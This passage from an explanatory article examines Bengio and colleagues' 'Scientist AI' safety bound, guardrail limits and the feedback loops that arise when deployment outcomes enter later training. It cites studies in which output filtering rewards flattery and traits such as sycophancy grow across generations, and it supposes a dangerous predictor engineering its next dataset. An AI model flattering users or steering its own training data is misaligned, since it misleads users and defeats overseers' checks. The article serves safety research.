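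| An objective that rewards preferred outcomes violates invariance | Informal argument |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Informal argument, with a proof for an idealised geometry |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | Informal argument |
| The predictor understands statements as people intend them | Assumption, with informal support |

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by giving each of them 100 dangerous replies. Its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

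Bengio and colleagues use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. One flaw could cause all the errors, such as a general tendency to underrate the danger of flattery. If one predictor in a million had that flaw, at least one in a million would make all the errors, however many replies were involved. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can break down if the harmful errors lie along directions in which many predictors have nearly the same loss. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether dangerous errors usually need separate causes. They may not, because neural networks often generalise one mistake to many similar cases.

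The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ depends on consequence-invariance. If the training signal does not depend on consequences, training can favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation with something it does respond to, such as gradient size. This removes the most obvious cause of a large $C_{\text{bad}}$ but does not quantify what remains.

Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

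The paper also gives a simpler argument that does not need $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This argument does not cover predictors from earlier in training, which was the motivation for a bound at every training step.

### What a developer can check

Invariance is hard to verify by querying the finished predictor. To demonstrate a violation, a tester has to find a relabelling that preserves the prior and moves the relevant events, which is easy for a point on a line and very hard for a stock market. Bengio and colleagues expect developers to build invariance into the objective. An auditor could at least check when the developer fixed the dataset, whether any later data entered the run, and how the developer chose between checkpoints.

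The safety argument covers only harm from misalignment in the predictor itself. It does not cover misuse, attacks on the training data, interactions between several predictors, or harm from ordinary errors. For example, if the data contain too little about a new chemical, the posterior may rate a dangerous use of it as safe, and a perfect predictor will repeat the mistake. The bound would not reflect this error, because it uses the same posterior to measure danger.

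The guardrail needs an extra assumption too, because many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects add. The total increase of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2%. A developer would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

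### When outcomes enter the next dataset

A predictor trained only on past data goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow developers to record what happens during use and add those records to a larger dataset for a later training run. They argue that the current predictor has no incentive to influence the records, because its training ended before they were made.

That argument holds for one training run, but the next predictor will learn from data that the previous one influenced. In the company example, repeated retraining on the profits alone would lead to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. A Scientist AI's dataset would also record each published forecast. With enough varied examples, a successor could learn how profits respond to forecasts, although its data would still reflect its predecessor's influence.

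A stronger feedback loop arises if a developer selects predictors by their results in use, for example by dropping the designs that perform badly with customers and basing the next generation on the most successful one. Each generation then acts as one round of the selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. Bengio and colleagues do not allow deployment outcomes to influence the selection of future predictors. Commercial developers may find that rule hard to follow because they normally replace products that work badly.

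Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, showed how easily such a loop can form. They had a small language model attempt 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, kept only the correct solutions and fine-tuned the next generation on them. The program that checked the solutions stood in for users, who are more likely to share answers that work. After five generations, the model solved roughly three times as many problems in two domains and five times as many in the third.

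Corrêa and colleagues proved that filtering a model's outputs before fine-tuning on them acts as a reward, even though no one gave the model a reward. If REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, gives a reward of 1 to outputs that people keep and 0 to the rest, only the kept outputs contribute to the update, so it has the same direction as fine-tuning on them. If users preferred to share flattering answers, fine-tuning on the shared answers would reward flattery.

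Retraining on a model's outputs without such a filter seems less dangerous. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on text from the previous one. The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the text consisted of documents, the traits grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials, and growth usually made the text less coherent.

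Traits grew much more reliably when the researchers started each generation from its predecessor's weights and trained it to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when every generation restarted from the original model. Developers who train a series of predictors therefore have some reason to start each one afresh and to avoid filtering the data by what users liked.

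Neither experiment used the Scientist AI's data format, and that format might weaken the loop. In that format, a record of an earlier predictor's answer is evidence about that predictor and does not directly train the next one to repeat the answer. But people would still influence which events are recorded. A dangerous predictor could also influence what people write and measure, which would undermine the assumption that nobody has engineered the next dataset. The safety bound covers a single training run, so it does not bound the risk from a long series of runs.

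### Progress towards a working system

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a complete Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting sources into records but does not give a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026), the organisation Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal to develop the system, announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. In September, it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for the system's development. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, still described the system as under construction.

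Ordinary language-model pretraining also uses a fixed collection of text, but it trains the model to imitate that text. Developers usually then train the model further using feedback on its answers. The pretraining text may also contain the results of earlier deployments. Corrêa and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 learned partly from web pages containing text users had produced with GPT-3.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a smaller experiment that fine-tunes an existing language model with the Scientist AI's objective and data format. This could show whether the method makes a model more honest or accurate, although the full design starts from an untrained network.
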